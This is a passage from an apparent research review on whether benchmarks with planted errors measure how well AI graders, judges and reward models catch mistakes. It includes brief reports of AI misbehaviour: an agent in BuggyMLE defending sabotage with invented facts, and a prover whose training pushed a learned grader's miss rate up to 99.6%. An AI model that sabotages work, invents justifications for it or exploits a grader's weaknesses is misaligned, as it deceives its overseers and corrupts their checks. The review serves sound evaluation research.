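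The paper's text doesn't match its table on the Python programs. According to the text, most frontier and judge models score between 94% and 100%. In the table, five judge models score in that range, but the best frontier model scores 72% and GPT-5.2 scores 38%. A Python program may compute the right answer, so a grader that focuses on the answer could prefer it even though the task was to write a Lean proof.

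Missing verdicts may explain some of the gap. The five scores for Opus 4.5 average 56.0%, but its overall score is 59.8%. Both figures fit 140 correct pairs, out of 250 for the average and 234 for the overall score. The scores of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 fit the same two totals. The breakdown therefore seems to count 16 pairs as failures that the overall score leaves out. Even if all 16 were Python pairs, GPT-5.2 would have scored only 56% on the remaining Python pairs.

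### What the comparison between strategies can show

It would be natural to read the table as a ranking of disguises, from Python programs that fool few judge models to long proofs that fool nearly all of them. But the strategies differ in more than the disguise:

| Strategy | Starting material | Source of the mistake | Did the prompt ask for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | Correct proof | Opus 4.5 | Yes |
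| Justification | Failed proof | DeepSeek or Gödel prover | No, only for comments |
| Python substitution | Theorem statement | Opus 4.5 | No, only for a program that solves the problem |
| Forced mistake | Theorem statement | Opus 4.5 | Yes |
| Verbose proof | Theorem statement | Opus 4.5 | No, only for a long, complex proof |

Only the minimal edits corrupt a seed solution. The justification pairs contain natural errors by other models, with comments added afterwards. The verbose proofs also seem to contain natural errors, since the printed prompt has no instruction to make mistakes. Opus 4.5 wrote long proofs, and the type checker identified those that failed.

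This selection can also change which theorems appear. A verbose pair requires a theorem that Opus 4.5 failed to prove at least once in three attempts, whereas a minimal edit requires only a correct proof to break. The verbose pairs may therefore involve harder theorems, in which case a low score on them could reflect the difficulty of the mathematics as much as the length of the proof.

The justification pairs have a similar limitation. The benchmark contains no uncommented copies of the failed proofs, so the scores don't show how many graders the comments fooled. A better test would present the same corrupted proof on its own, with comments, and with extra correct steps. Any difference in the miss rate would come from the added text.

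Opus 4.5 was both the main author of the incorrect answers and the best grader. It may have been better at recognising its own mistakes, or it may simply have been the strongest model. With 50 pairs per strategy, its scores are too close to rank the strategies by difficulty. It scored 46% on minimal edits and 60% on verbose proofs, a difference of seven pairs that could easily be chance. CompassJudger-14B's drop from 100% to 2% is too large to be chance.

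### Newer models and newer tests

Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models at the top of this table, so the scores are a poor guide to current graders. More recent tests in other subjects suggest that the best models now catch obvious errors easily but still miss some subtle ones.

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested twelve models on calculations from medical physics, such as how long to run a radiotherapy machine. Half of the calculations contained one planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and rejected at most 4% of the correct calculations. But most of the errors were large. Nusrat estimates that a checker could catch 37% of them without doing any calculation, while rejecting 5% of the correct results.

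A further test introduced one small error in 20 cases by leaving out a correction for distance. Some treatment calculations need this correction because radiation weakens with the square of the distance from its source. The correction factor is ((100 + d)/100)², where d is the depth of the maximum dose in centimetres. At a depth of 1.5 cm the factor is 1.03, so leaving it out changes the result by only 3%, and every other line of the worksheet can still be right.

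Three of the strongest models caught this omission in every worksheet, but three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, usually missed the omission even though it had applied the correction in 17 of the 20 cases when it did the calculation itself. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but accepted 6 of 20 wrong results when it saw only the final number.

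Nusrat's design also avoids the main problem with comparing strategies in FormalRewardBench. Each error appears once in a full worksheet and once as a bare result, with the same inputs, so only the visible working changes. Four of the seven models outside the top five rejected correct results significantly more often when the working was hidden.

A grader can also notice an error and still accept the answer. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), some models described the planted flaw in their reply and then marked the problem as solved. This counts as a miss, even though the flaw wasn't too subtle for the model to notice. GPT-6 Astra recognised the flaw in all 30 attempts in one part of the study. To measure subtlety, a tester should therefore read the grader's explanation as well as its verdict.

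No grader, however capable, can detect some errors without outside information. For example, a paper that misquotes another paper may still read well. Zubeldia and colleagues injected errors into astrophysics papers and tested a version of Claude Code with detailed instructions. It found 91% of the numerical errors, partly by running its own calculations, but only 27% of the citation errors. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. *Skepthical*, a system that has to retrieve them, found 47% of the citation errors. On machine-learning papers, Claude Code found 60% of the citation errors, probably because the model had already learned more of that literature.

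Training on failures seems to help a great deal with grading Lean proofs. Ulusan and colleagues found that models specialised in writing proofs were the worst at grading them, and suggested that these models had learned only from correct proofs. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, trained two fairly small models on Lean's verdicts for 4.84 million programs, more than half of which had failed. One model gives a quick verdict and the other predicts Lean's messages line by line. A proof passes only if both accept it.

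The pair correctly predicted Lean's verdict for 87.8% of 68,932 programs from three public provers. Its false rejection rate was 2.6%, which implies a miss rate of about 19%. The test used natural errors and single proofs, so the result isn't comparable with the scores on FormalRewardBench.

Milikic and colleagues then trained another prover with some rewards from the pair and the rest from Lean. The pair's miss rate on that prover's proofs rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250. In a run with a much smaller grader, the miss rate reached 99.6%. A catch rate measured before training can therefore overstate how many errors a grader will catch later in training.

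## Whether injected errors resemble the errors models make

Premise 2 requires injected errors to be like the errors a grader will meet in use. "Like" can mean at least four different things here:

| Sense | What it claims | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | People can't tell injected errors from natural ones | Mix the two and ask people to sort them |
| Proportions | The same types of error occur equally often | Classify a sample of each and compare the counts |
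| Difficulty | Graders miss both kinds equally often | Run the same graders on both |
| Ranking | Both kinds put graders in the same order | Compare the order on each set |

To estimate how often a grader will catch errors in use, a tester needs injected errors that are as hard to catch as natural ones. A tester who only has to choose the better of two graders just needs the graders to rank in the same order on both kinds of error. Suppose three graders catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the injected errors, but 80%, 70% and 60% of the natural ones. The order is the same, although every catch rate is at least 15 percentage points too high on the injected errors. If the three had caught 60%, 70% and 80% of the injected errors, the average catch rate would be the same for both kinds of error, but the order would be reversed.

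Injected errors can look like models' own errors and occur in the same proportions, yet still differ from them. For example, both sets could be 70% arithmetic slips and 30% misreadings, but the slips could be in single-digit division in one set and long multiplication in the other. People who can't tell two kinds of bug apart may also miss a difference that affects a language model.

The source of the natural errors used for comparison also matters. A judge that grades AI-written code will see errors made by AI models, but much of the research on realism compares injected errors with those made by students, language learners or professional programmers.

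### Appearance and proportions

In *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) showed 11 people with Python experience a mix of real GitHub bugs and synthetic ones. Each bug came with its fix, its error log and a short description by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the participants' 377 verdicts, 55% were right. They called 45% of the synthetic bugs synthetic, but also 35% of the real ones. With this many verdicts, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 60%, so they could barely tell real bugs from synthetic ones.

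However, nobody had told the model to make these mistakes. Pham and colleagues deleted the body of a function or class from a working repository and had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite it from the surrounding code and documentation. Of 21,804 rewritten versions, they kept the 9,459 that ran but failed at least one test. In one example, the new code did not handle invalid input. In another, it used a similarly named library function whose output was slightly different. The model made these errors naturally, although the task was artificial. They may therefore be better than the bugs from GitHub for testing a grader of AI-written code, whether or not people can tell the two apart.

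In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 37 beginners' exercises and asked for programs that compile, contain exactly one logical error and could be a student's attempt. They compared these with about 74,000 distinct faulty programs by students at Virginia Tech.

Two annotators then judged 401 programs without knowing who had written them. Claude Sonnet 4 had written 196, with further copies of the model criticising and revising its drafts. The annotators took 164 of these (84%) for student work. The paper doesn't report how often they took the students' own programs for student work, so we can't tell whether they could distinguish the two. A rate well above 84%, such as 98%, would show that they had some ability to do so.

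The annotators also rated how well each error reflected a real beginner's misconception. Claude's errors averaged 4.27 out of 5, and the students' own errors only 3.78. Keramati and colleagues explain this by the mix of error types:

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as off by one | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstood task or algorithm | 14.6% | 16.8% |
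| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Variable scope, data type or endless loop | 10.8% | 1.0% |
| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Faulty conditions and boundaries account for 68% of Claude's errors but only 37% of the students'. The annotators easily recognised these textbook mistakes as misconceptions. The difference is partly due to the prompt, which asks for exactly one error and so excludes the muddled programs with several faults that real students also hand in.

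The difference in proportions is large enough to distort a catch rate. A grader that catches 95% of condition and boundary errors and 60% of all others would catch 84% of Claude's errors and 73% of the students'. A tester who knows both mixes can correct for this:

expected catch rate in use = sum over types of (share of the type in use × catch rate on injected errors of that type)

The correction needs injected errors of every type, but Claude's sample contained no scope errors. The correction also adjusts only for the proportions of error types, and assumes that an injected boundary error is as hard to notice as a natural one.

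Keramati and colleagues also measured how many structural changes it would take to turn a synthetic program into the most similar student program. The average was about 16 for Claude in its best setting, and between 81 and 101 for GPT-5. The distance was larger on exercises where students had needed more attempts. A small distance doesn't mean that errors appear in the right proportions, because an injector that repeatedly copied one rare student error would get a perfect score.

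An older study of learners' English shows an even clearer difference between how realistic generated errors look and how closely their proportions match those of real errors. *Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) trained a small translation model to turn correct sentences into faulty ones and sampled its output in three ways. For each sampling method, one evaluator looked for 50 generated sentences mixed with 50 real ones and marked only those that seemed clearly artificial.

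The paper reports a best F1 score of 39.39 and concludes that most of the sentences pass as human-written. F1 combines precision (the share of marked sentences that were generated) with recall (the share of generated sentences that the evaluator marked). The score makes the sentences look more convincing than they were, since an evaluator who marked all 100 would have scored 66.7. The published precision and recall imply that the evaluator classified 60, 56 and 50 of the 100 sentences correctly.

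The score of 50, equivalent to guessing, was for beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences as it writes and favours the most probable. Yet when Kasewa and colleagues classified a sample of beam-search errors by part of speech, 43% involved nouns, compared with 13% of real learners' errors. They warn that their labelling may have differed from the original annotators', though this is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. Someone who judges one sentence at a time can't see that the whole set has too many noun errors. The same limit applies to the realism ratings in *BuggyMLE*.

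### Natural and prompted errors in RewardBench 2

Comparing difficulty requires running graders on both kinds of error. Malik and colleagues did this for the factual part of RewardBench 2, where each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. They collected answers from nine models, some as ordinary attempts and others with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. Models given that instruction wrote new answers containing errors instead of corrupting an existing correct answer.

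GPT-4o then judged which answers were accurate, and Malik and colleagues used its labels to assemble sets of four answers. As a second check, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which answer in each set was the most accurate. They discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which Claude and GPT-4o disagreed.

Malik and colleagues tried three versions of the test, with wrong answers that were all natural, all prompted, or a mixture. Reward models found the natural errors hardest, which Malik and colleagues take as a sign that these models are good at detecting errors made on request. They still chose a mixture of 213 natural and 269 prompted answers, because using only natural errors would have left too few questions. They don't report scores for the three versions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

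Prompted errors may well be easier for reward models to detect. One wrong answer in the paper's examples claims cricket has a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, although the paper doesn't specify whether this answer was prompted. Two other differences between the sets could also have contributed.

Prompted and natural errors also differ in the quality of their labels. The instruction to make an error is evidence that a prompted answer is wrong, while the only evidence for a natural error is the opinion of the checking models. Claude's check shows only that one answer is the best of four, so a set with two accurate answers could pass. Such sets would lower a reward model's score even if natural errors were no harder to notice.

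Injected and natural errors also differ in the questions they occur on. Models can make errors on request about anything, including subjects they usually answer correctly, whereas natural errors occur mostly on questions that are hard for models. Reward models are built from similar language models, so they probably lack the same knowledge. A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of injection should use the same questions for both kinds of error. When predicting a catch rate, however, the researcher should keep the difference, because most of the wrong answers a grader receives in practice will be to the hard questions.

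### Natural bugs and mutants in the same designs

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) uses the same task for injected errors and errors made by models. It tests whether language models can review Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, without running the code. The reviewer sees a specification and one module, and has to say whether the module is correct. Most of the faulty modules are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models, with the failures confirmed by simulation.

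For 42 designs, Mahmud had a natural bug by a model and also a mutant, a copy of the correct module with one small rule-based change. Twelve models reviewed all of them, for a total of 504 verdicts on each kind:

| | Natural bugs | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules accepted | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed natural bugs about three times as often as mutants. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than mutants, one missed equally many, and one missed fewer. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, made nine of the 28 misses on natural bugs and four of the nine on mutants. The other eleven models missed 19 natural bugs and 5 mutants in 462 verdicts on each kind, so the gap doesn't depend on one weak model. It could still depend on a few bugs, because all twelve models reviewed the same 42 of each kind.

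These mutants are much cruder than most of the errors in earlier sections. Each one changes a single operator or constant, for example by turning "and" into "or", so the result is weak evidence about the bugs a language model writes when told to make them plausible. The type of change also mattered among the mutants. In the full set of 50, the reviewers missed 6 of the 120 mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression (5%, close to the rate for natural bugs), but only 4 of the other 480.

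Mahmud also found that some of the supposed natural bugs were harmless. In six of the benchmark's original 120 designs, the "buggy" module had the same logic as the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator works. Three of these modules contained an explicit delay, so their output arrived too late for the test. The other three differed from the reference only in the first moments of the simulation.

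The twelve models accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 verdicts, and the benchmark counted each acceptance as a missed bug. These were half of all 118 misses, and removing the six modules lowered the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%. Most models had also seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned code generator, but all of those misses came from three of the six modules, the ones with delays.

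The comparison of natural bugs and mutants excludes the six designs, so their bad labels did not cause the gap. But the audit shows that natural errors can easily look harder than they are. In hardware design, one person could find the faults by inspecting simulation results and code. There is no simulator for the factual answers in RewardBench 2, so a similar audit would require checking the claims in each answer.

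### Contradictions and withdrawn papers

The largest reported difference between injected and real mistakes comes from peer review. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (*Beyond Imitation*, 2026) added contradictions to 257 papers from AI conferences. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, then contradicted one passage at each distance from the paper's main claims. Each contradiction went into a separate copy of the paper, which gave 1,164 faulty copies. The distance serves as a measure of how serious the error is.

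Teo and colleagues tested three older review systems and their own, which reads a paper three times before reviewing it. A system succeeded if at least one of its four reviews identified the contradiction. Their system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best. All four systems found fewer of the contradictions in minor details.

The real mistakes came from papers that their authors had withdrawn, with the authors' explanations as the answer key. A judge model decided whether each review raised the same problem, or at least a similar one:

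| Review system | Similar problem | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| AgentReview | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| AI Reviewer | 13.7% | 9.0% |
| LLM-Review | 5.2% | 2.4% |

All the systems did worse on the withdrawn papers than on the injected contradictions, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to injection. These papers are mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the review systems were designed for machine learning. The answer key is also vague. One explanation is only that Lemma 9 has a flaw. The new system's review included doubts about the proof of Lemma 9, but the judge did not count this as the same problem.

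The errors also differ in how a reader can find them. A reader can find an injected contradiction by comparing two passages, because the rest of the paper still contains the original claim. A false lemma may be consistent with everything else in the paper, so finding it requires working through the mathematics. The comparison would be fairer if it used false steps injected into mathematical proofs, or real contradictions collected from machine-learning papers.

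Teo and colleagues also asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% did not fit well with the neighbouring sentences. The researchers argue that this awkwardness should make the test easier, so the systems' poor results are all the more worrying. That is a reasonable reading of low scores, but the awkwardness also makes a high score less reassuring, because a system could pick out sentences that fit poorly without recognising the contradictions.

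### Do both kinds rank graders in the same order?

In the RewardBench 2 paper, Malik and colleagues compare natural errors with prompted ones. Within each version, they either drew the four answers at random from all the models or took all four from the same model. They then report that scores under "these different combination methods" correlate at more than 0.85. The phrase seems to refer to the two ways of choosing answers, so the correlation doesn't show whether prompted errors resemble natural ones.

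The correlation almost certainly refers to these two ways of drawing answers. The paper reports "no clear difference in difficulty" between the methods, which would contradict its finding that natural errors were the hardest if the methods were the three versions of the test. It also concludes that "neither setting" would favour particular reward models, and "neither" fits two methods better than three versions. The paper therefore doesn't show whether natural and prompted errors rank reward models alike.

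In Mahmud's data, ranking the twelve reviewers by their published accuracy gives nearly the same order for natural bugs and mutants, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The rankings agree mainly because both tests include the same 42 correct modules, and most of the reviewers' mistakes are false rejections of these modules. These false rejections make up about 111 of 139 mistakes in the test with natural bugs and 104 of 113 in the test with mutants.

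The counts of missed bugs would be a better basis for comparison, but they are too small. The model o4-mini missed three natural bugs and no mutants, while Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no natural bugs and one mutant. The models' ranking reverses between natural bugs and mutants, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

In Teo and colleagues' study, the new system came first on both injected contradictions and withdrawn papers. The order of the other systems on withdrawn papers depends on the scoring. AgentReview beats AI Reviewer if a similar problem counts as a match, but loses to it if the problem must be the same.

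Another reason to expect the order to change is that a test set written by a single injector could help or hurt the graders related to it. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text by the language model they were built from, which is why they collected answers from many models. Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect with judges when they changed the model that wrote their conversations.

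Researchers can also check directly whether a test predicts how well graders do in use, without comparing errors. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. Of the benchmark's six parts, the factual one had the highest correlation, even though more than half of its wrong answers were prompted. This is good evidence that a partly injected test can be useful for ranking graders. But the reward models ranged from very weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and the paper doesn't calculate the correlation separately for natural and prompted errors.

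The scores were a poorer guide when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model. Reward models that were built from the same family as the model in training and scored between about 50 and 69 on RewardBench 2 led to similar results. Three built from a different model scored between 69 and 73 but gave clearly worse results. More realistic errors in the test would probably not have revealed this, because the problem was a mismatch between the reward model and the model it was training.

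### When an exact copy is easier to catch

An injected error can match a natural one word for word and still be easier to notice. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They tried to teach three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to correct their own mistakes when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudokus.

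Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions. They trained another copy on data in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four injected errors. Each wrong step was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. This copy was trained to predict the admission and the correction, but never the wrong step. The researchers created the errors with a set of rules, which they chose after looking at the mistakes that models trained on correct solutions actually made, such as forgetting to carry a digit.

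The training improved accuracy by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, two of the models gained about ten points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and had the second copy continue. Some of these errors came from the injector and others from the copy trained only on correct solutions:

| Model and task | Response | Injected errors | Natural errors |
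|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Noticed the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected it | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Noticed the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Noticed the error | 94% | 8% |

Wu, Kapur and colleagues used multiplication problems to test whether the rules had produced the wrong kinds of error, which would explain the failure. They took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model, stopped just before the first wrong step, and had the injector generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. In at least 95% of cases, one of these was identical to the model's own error. They still attribute the failure to a mismatch between the injected errors and the model's own.

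These two claims are compatible because the coverage test measured only part of what has to match. The chance that training includes a given error in a given situation is

P(situation and error) = P(situation) × P(error, given the situation)

The coverage test measured whether the injector could produce the same wrong text as the model at the exact step where the model had failed. During training, however, the injector chose steps at random from correct solutions, so it also placed many errors at steps the model would have got right.

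Appearing once in 10,000 attempts is also a weak test, because an error with only a 0.03% chance per attempt would pass it 95% of the time. But the injector had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact natural error in about 70% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 30% for Gemma 3. Qwen2.5 was also much better at detecting its natural errors, so a close match in frequency may help. However, Qwen2.5 was a specialised mathematics model, which could also explain the difference.

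Wu, Kapur and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing which steps to corrupt and saw no improvement. The remaining difference may be whether an error conflicts with the model's own calculation. If an injector adds the line "12 ÷ 3 = 5" to a pen-problem solution written by a model that can divide, the model's own result of 4 conflicts with the text. If the model wrote that line because it calculated 5, checking it may produce 5 again.

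The results on multiplication fit this explanation. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time. The researchers don't settle on an exact mechanism, but one possibility they suggest is that a model learns to calculate and to check separately, without learning to use the result of the check to change its calculation.

This result suggests a possible problem for graders in general but doesn't show how large it is, because the models were small, a set of rules injected the errors, and the task was to continue a solution after an error rather than grade one. Nobody measured coverage for Sudoku, where the drop was steepest. Chen and colleagues, who used a trained injector, had mixed results on natural errors.

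How closely the grader is related to the model that made the errors probably matters too. In this experiment, the two were copies of the same model with slightly different training, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. A judge from another model family may calculate 4 where the other model calculated 5, and would then catch the natural error as easily as an injected one. The gap should therefore be widest when a model grades its own answers or those of a closely related model.

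## Traces that the injector leaves in the text

An injected error can also be easier to catch if the surrounding text contains a **trace**, a sign that somebody altered the text or that a machine wrote it. A trace undermines Premise 3 only if it is also a **shortcut**, meaning that a grader uses it instead of judging whether the answer is correct. A tester can find traces by comparing corrupted answers with correct ones, but finding a shortcut requires an experiment on a particular grader, and another grader may ignore the same trace.

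If every corrupted pen solution contains the odd wording "divided by", for example, a judge that does the division may ignore the wording, and its catch rate would be valid. But a reward model trained on thousands of pairs of correct and corrupted solutions like these might learn only to spot the wording.

### What traces look like

The simplest trace is length. HaluEval is a collection of questions with correct answers and false ones that ChatGPT wrote when asked to hallucinate. *Chainpoll* (2023) reports that the false answers to HaluEval's general-knowledge questions average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. A rule that rejects every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore miss about 5% of the false answers and wrongly reject about 10% of the correct ones. *Chainpoll* left the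 data out of its own tests because success based on length would not carry over to natural errors.

False answers can differ noticeably in length from correct ones even when the same model writes both. In PHANTOM, a set of questions about company filings, Llama-3.3-70B wrote both the correct and the false answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs and found that the false answers average 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. The shortest false answer has 28 words, while half of the correct answers have 25 or fewer.

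False and correct answers also differ in how closely they follow the filing's wording. Chen, Zhu and Wang measured what share of each answer's three-word sequences also occur in the filing. The median was 34% for false answers and 55% for correct ones. Many correct answers are close to quotations and others are loose paraphrases, while the false ones mostly lie in between. This pattern would fit false answers made by changing or inserting claims in an otherwise accurate text. The comparison did not test whether a detector could use this difference to identify false answers.

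An injector may also leave a comment defending the error it inserted, as the agent in *BuggyMLE* did when it justified its sabotage with invented facts. Ulusan and colleagues deliberately added such justifications to failed proofs, because judges tend to favour detailed explanations whether or not they are correct. These comments could cause a judge that trusts explanations to miss more errors, or help one that has learned to distrust defensive comments catch more than it would in ordinary text.

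Later steps that no longer follow can also reveal an edit. In version (c) of the pen solution, the second line ends with 5 groups and the third line begins with 4. A grader can notice the mismatch without knowing what 12 ÷ 3 is. Someone who believed the result was 5 would probably have continued with 5, as in version (a). The grader is right to reject version (c), but this doesn't show that it would catch the same false division in a consistent solution. Injectors that write a diff avoid incidental rewording, but they can leave this kind of mismatch if they change one line and not the lines that depend on it.

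Finally, the two answers in a pair can have different authors. In HellaSwag, a set of short texts with a choice of endings, people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. According to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), no other known set is as easy to solve from the options alone. In FormalRewardBench, different language models wrote the two answers.

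### Four tests for traces

Many studies of traces report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which applies to any method that scores how suspicious each answer looks. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

For example, suppose the score is an answer's word count. If two wrong answers have 6 and 9 words and two correct ones have 4 and 7, the wrong answer is longer in three of the four wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The published figures for PHANTOM imply an AUROC of at least about 0.69 for length alone.

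There are four common tests:

| Test | Positive result | What it shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier sees the answers without the question | It beats chance | The answers alone give away the label, through a trace or through an error that is visible without the question | A better classifier might succeed |
| Length-only baseline | Length predicts the label | Wrong and correct answers differ in length, which also happens with natural errors | Every other kind of trace |
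| Lexical baseline, which compares words only | Word choice predicts the label | The wording differs, perhaps partly because of the error itself | Traces in layout, word order or reasoning |
| Detector moved to another injector's output | Its score drops | It had learned features of the first injector, or the new errors are harder | Traces that the injectors share |

The first three tests check for traces but don't show whether a given grader uses them. Moving a detector to new data comes closer to testing for shortcuts, but the result applies only to that detector.

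The most thorough use of the first test was on multiple-choice questions, a related kind of data, rather than on edited correct answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, which has four options and draws on human examinations, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options because GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong ones, it was right 41% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It was right 61% of the time on a version of MMLU in which a model had written the questions and all the options.

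Without the training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so it did not fully use the available cues. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that sees the question might not use these cues at all. However, one classifier gives only a lower bound on how much the options reveal.

Picking the right option without seeing the question can also be harmless. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose four options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. But it might also infer that the question is about recycling, which requires knowledge. *BenchMarker* therefore has models guess the question as well, and reports a shortcut only if they pick the right option but guess the wrong question.

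Injected errors raise the same difficulty. A classifier that sees version (a) of the pen solution without the question can reject it because 12 ÷ 3 is not 5, as a grader should. Version (b) is wrong only because it contradicts the question, so a classifier that can pick out such answers without seeing the question must be relying on something other than the error. The test is therefore most informative for errors that depend on the question.

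Wrong answers can differ in length from correct ones even when no error was injected, so length differences in injected errors need to be compared with those in natural errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had two models answer ordinary factual questions and a third model mark the answers. The wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.67 for one model and 0.69 for the other. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of how models interpret chest X-rays, length predicted natural hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.782. Length was useless as a predictor for narrow questions with uniformly short answers, where the AUROC was 0.449.

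A length AUROC of 0.68 for a set of injected errors would thus not be unusual. A figure far higher than for natural errors on the same questions would be a concern. Whatever the figure, a grader that relies on length would be using a shortcut, and it would reject long correct answers in practice. Some detectors may already rely on length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the scores of Eigenscore, a detector based on a model's internal activity, correlated with answer length at more than 0.8 for both models.

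### A lexical baseline on hallucination benchmarks

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used a lexical baseline to check the results of 22 hallucination detectors on six benchmarks. Most of the detectors look for signs of a false answer in a language model's internal activity. Four of the benchmarks put a correct and a false answer together in the prompt. The other two use answers that a model wrote freely and that were labeled afterwards.

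The baseline ignores the model and compares only the wording of the two answers:

s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(reference answer))

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word weights, which are high for words that occur often in that text but rarely in others. The cosine between two texts' lists is 1 if the weights have the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words.

This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A score of 0.96 on HaluEval therefore does not show that a detector can recognise a hallucination, since comparing words does at least as well. But the formula needs both answers. A high score shows that their wording differs, and a grader that sees only one answer might not be able to tell whether it is the correct or the hallucinated one.

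The results also illustrate the difference between a trace and a shortcut. HaluEval has a very strong trace, yet 15 of the 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on it, close to guessing. They evidently neither used the trace nor recognised the false answers by other means. Two detectors scored 1.00, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to the way the benchmark is built.

They tested this explanation on DRIFT, their own detector. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when a model answered the questions freely. They conclude that most of the original score came from the trace. That is plausible, but the second test also replaced requested errors with natural ones, and natural errors can be harder to detect for other reasons. In another table in the paper, DRIFT scores only 0.64 when trained and tested on HaluEval, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

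The contrast with freely written answers is also less clear-cut than one of the paper's diagrams suggests. The diagram shows the lexical baseline at about 0.50 on the two benchmarks of such answers, but the results table lists 0.77 for one of them, HaluBench, and no figure for the other.

Little of this evidence concerns edited correct answers. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, which comes fairly close, but TruthfulQA's reference answers didn't come from corrupting solutions. *PARALLAX* shows how large traces can get when a benchmark's builders don't control for them, but it doesn't give a figure for a careful pipeline that changes one step.

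### Moving a detector to other injectors and to real errors

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, collected about 38,000 human-written reviews of machine-learning papers and had Qwen3-32B rewrite individual sentences so that they made false claims about the paper. The instruction specified one of 205 narrow error types, such as giving a citation the wrong year. The pipeline used a second prompt to check whether each rewrite had changed the meaning, and discarded those that hadn't.

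They then trained another copy of Qwen3-32B to detect the altered reviews. To check whether it had learned patterns specific to the injector, they made new test sets with Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B as injectors, otherwise following the same procedure. On whole reviews from two conferences, the detector's F1 scores were 89.8 and 89.1 for the original injector's errors, 87.8 and 87.9 for Mistral's, and 91.7 and 89.2 for Llama's. The largest change was in the miss rate for one conference, which rose from 11.7% to 16.1% with Mistral.

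Lin and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises false claims rather than superficial features of the text. The result makes it unlikely that the detector relied on features specific to Qwen's writing. But all three injectors are language models that insert sentences into reviews written by people, so a detector that had learned to spot machine-written sentences could also have passed this test.

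Some evidence suggests that models share such habits. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) had several models write wrong options for the same questions. The models' options resembled one another but were generally unlike those written by people. Moving a detector from one model's output to another's would not expose a trace that both models share.

A better check is to use errors that no injector wrote. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews alongside the papers and found 20 that contained a false claim. They did this without seeing any detector's output. The detectors had trained only on injected errors from a different conference:

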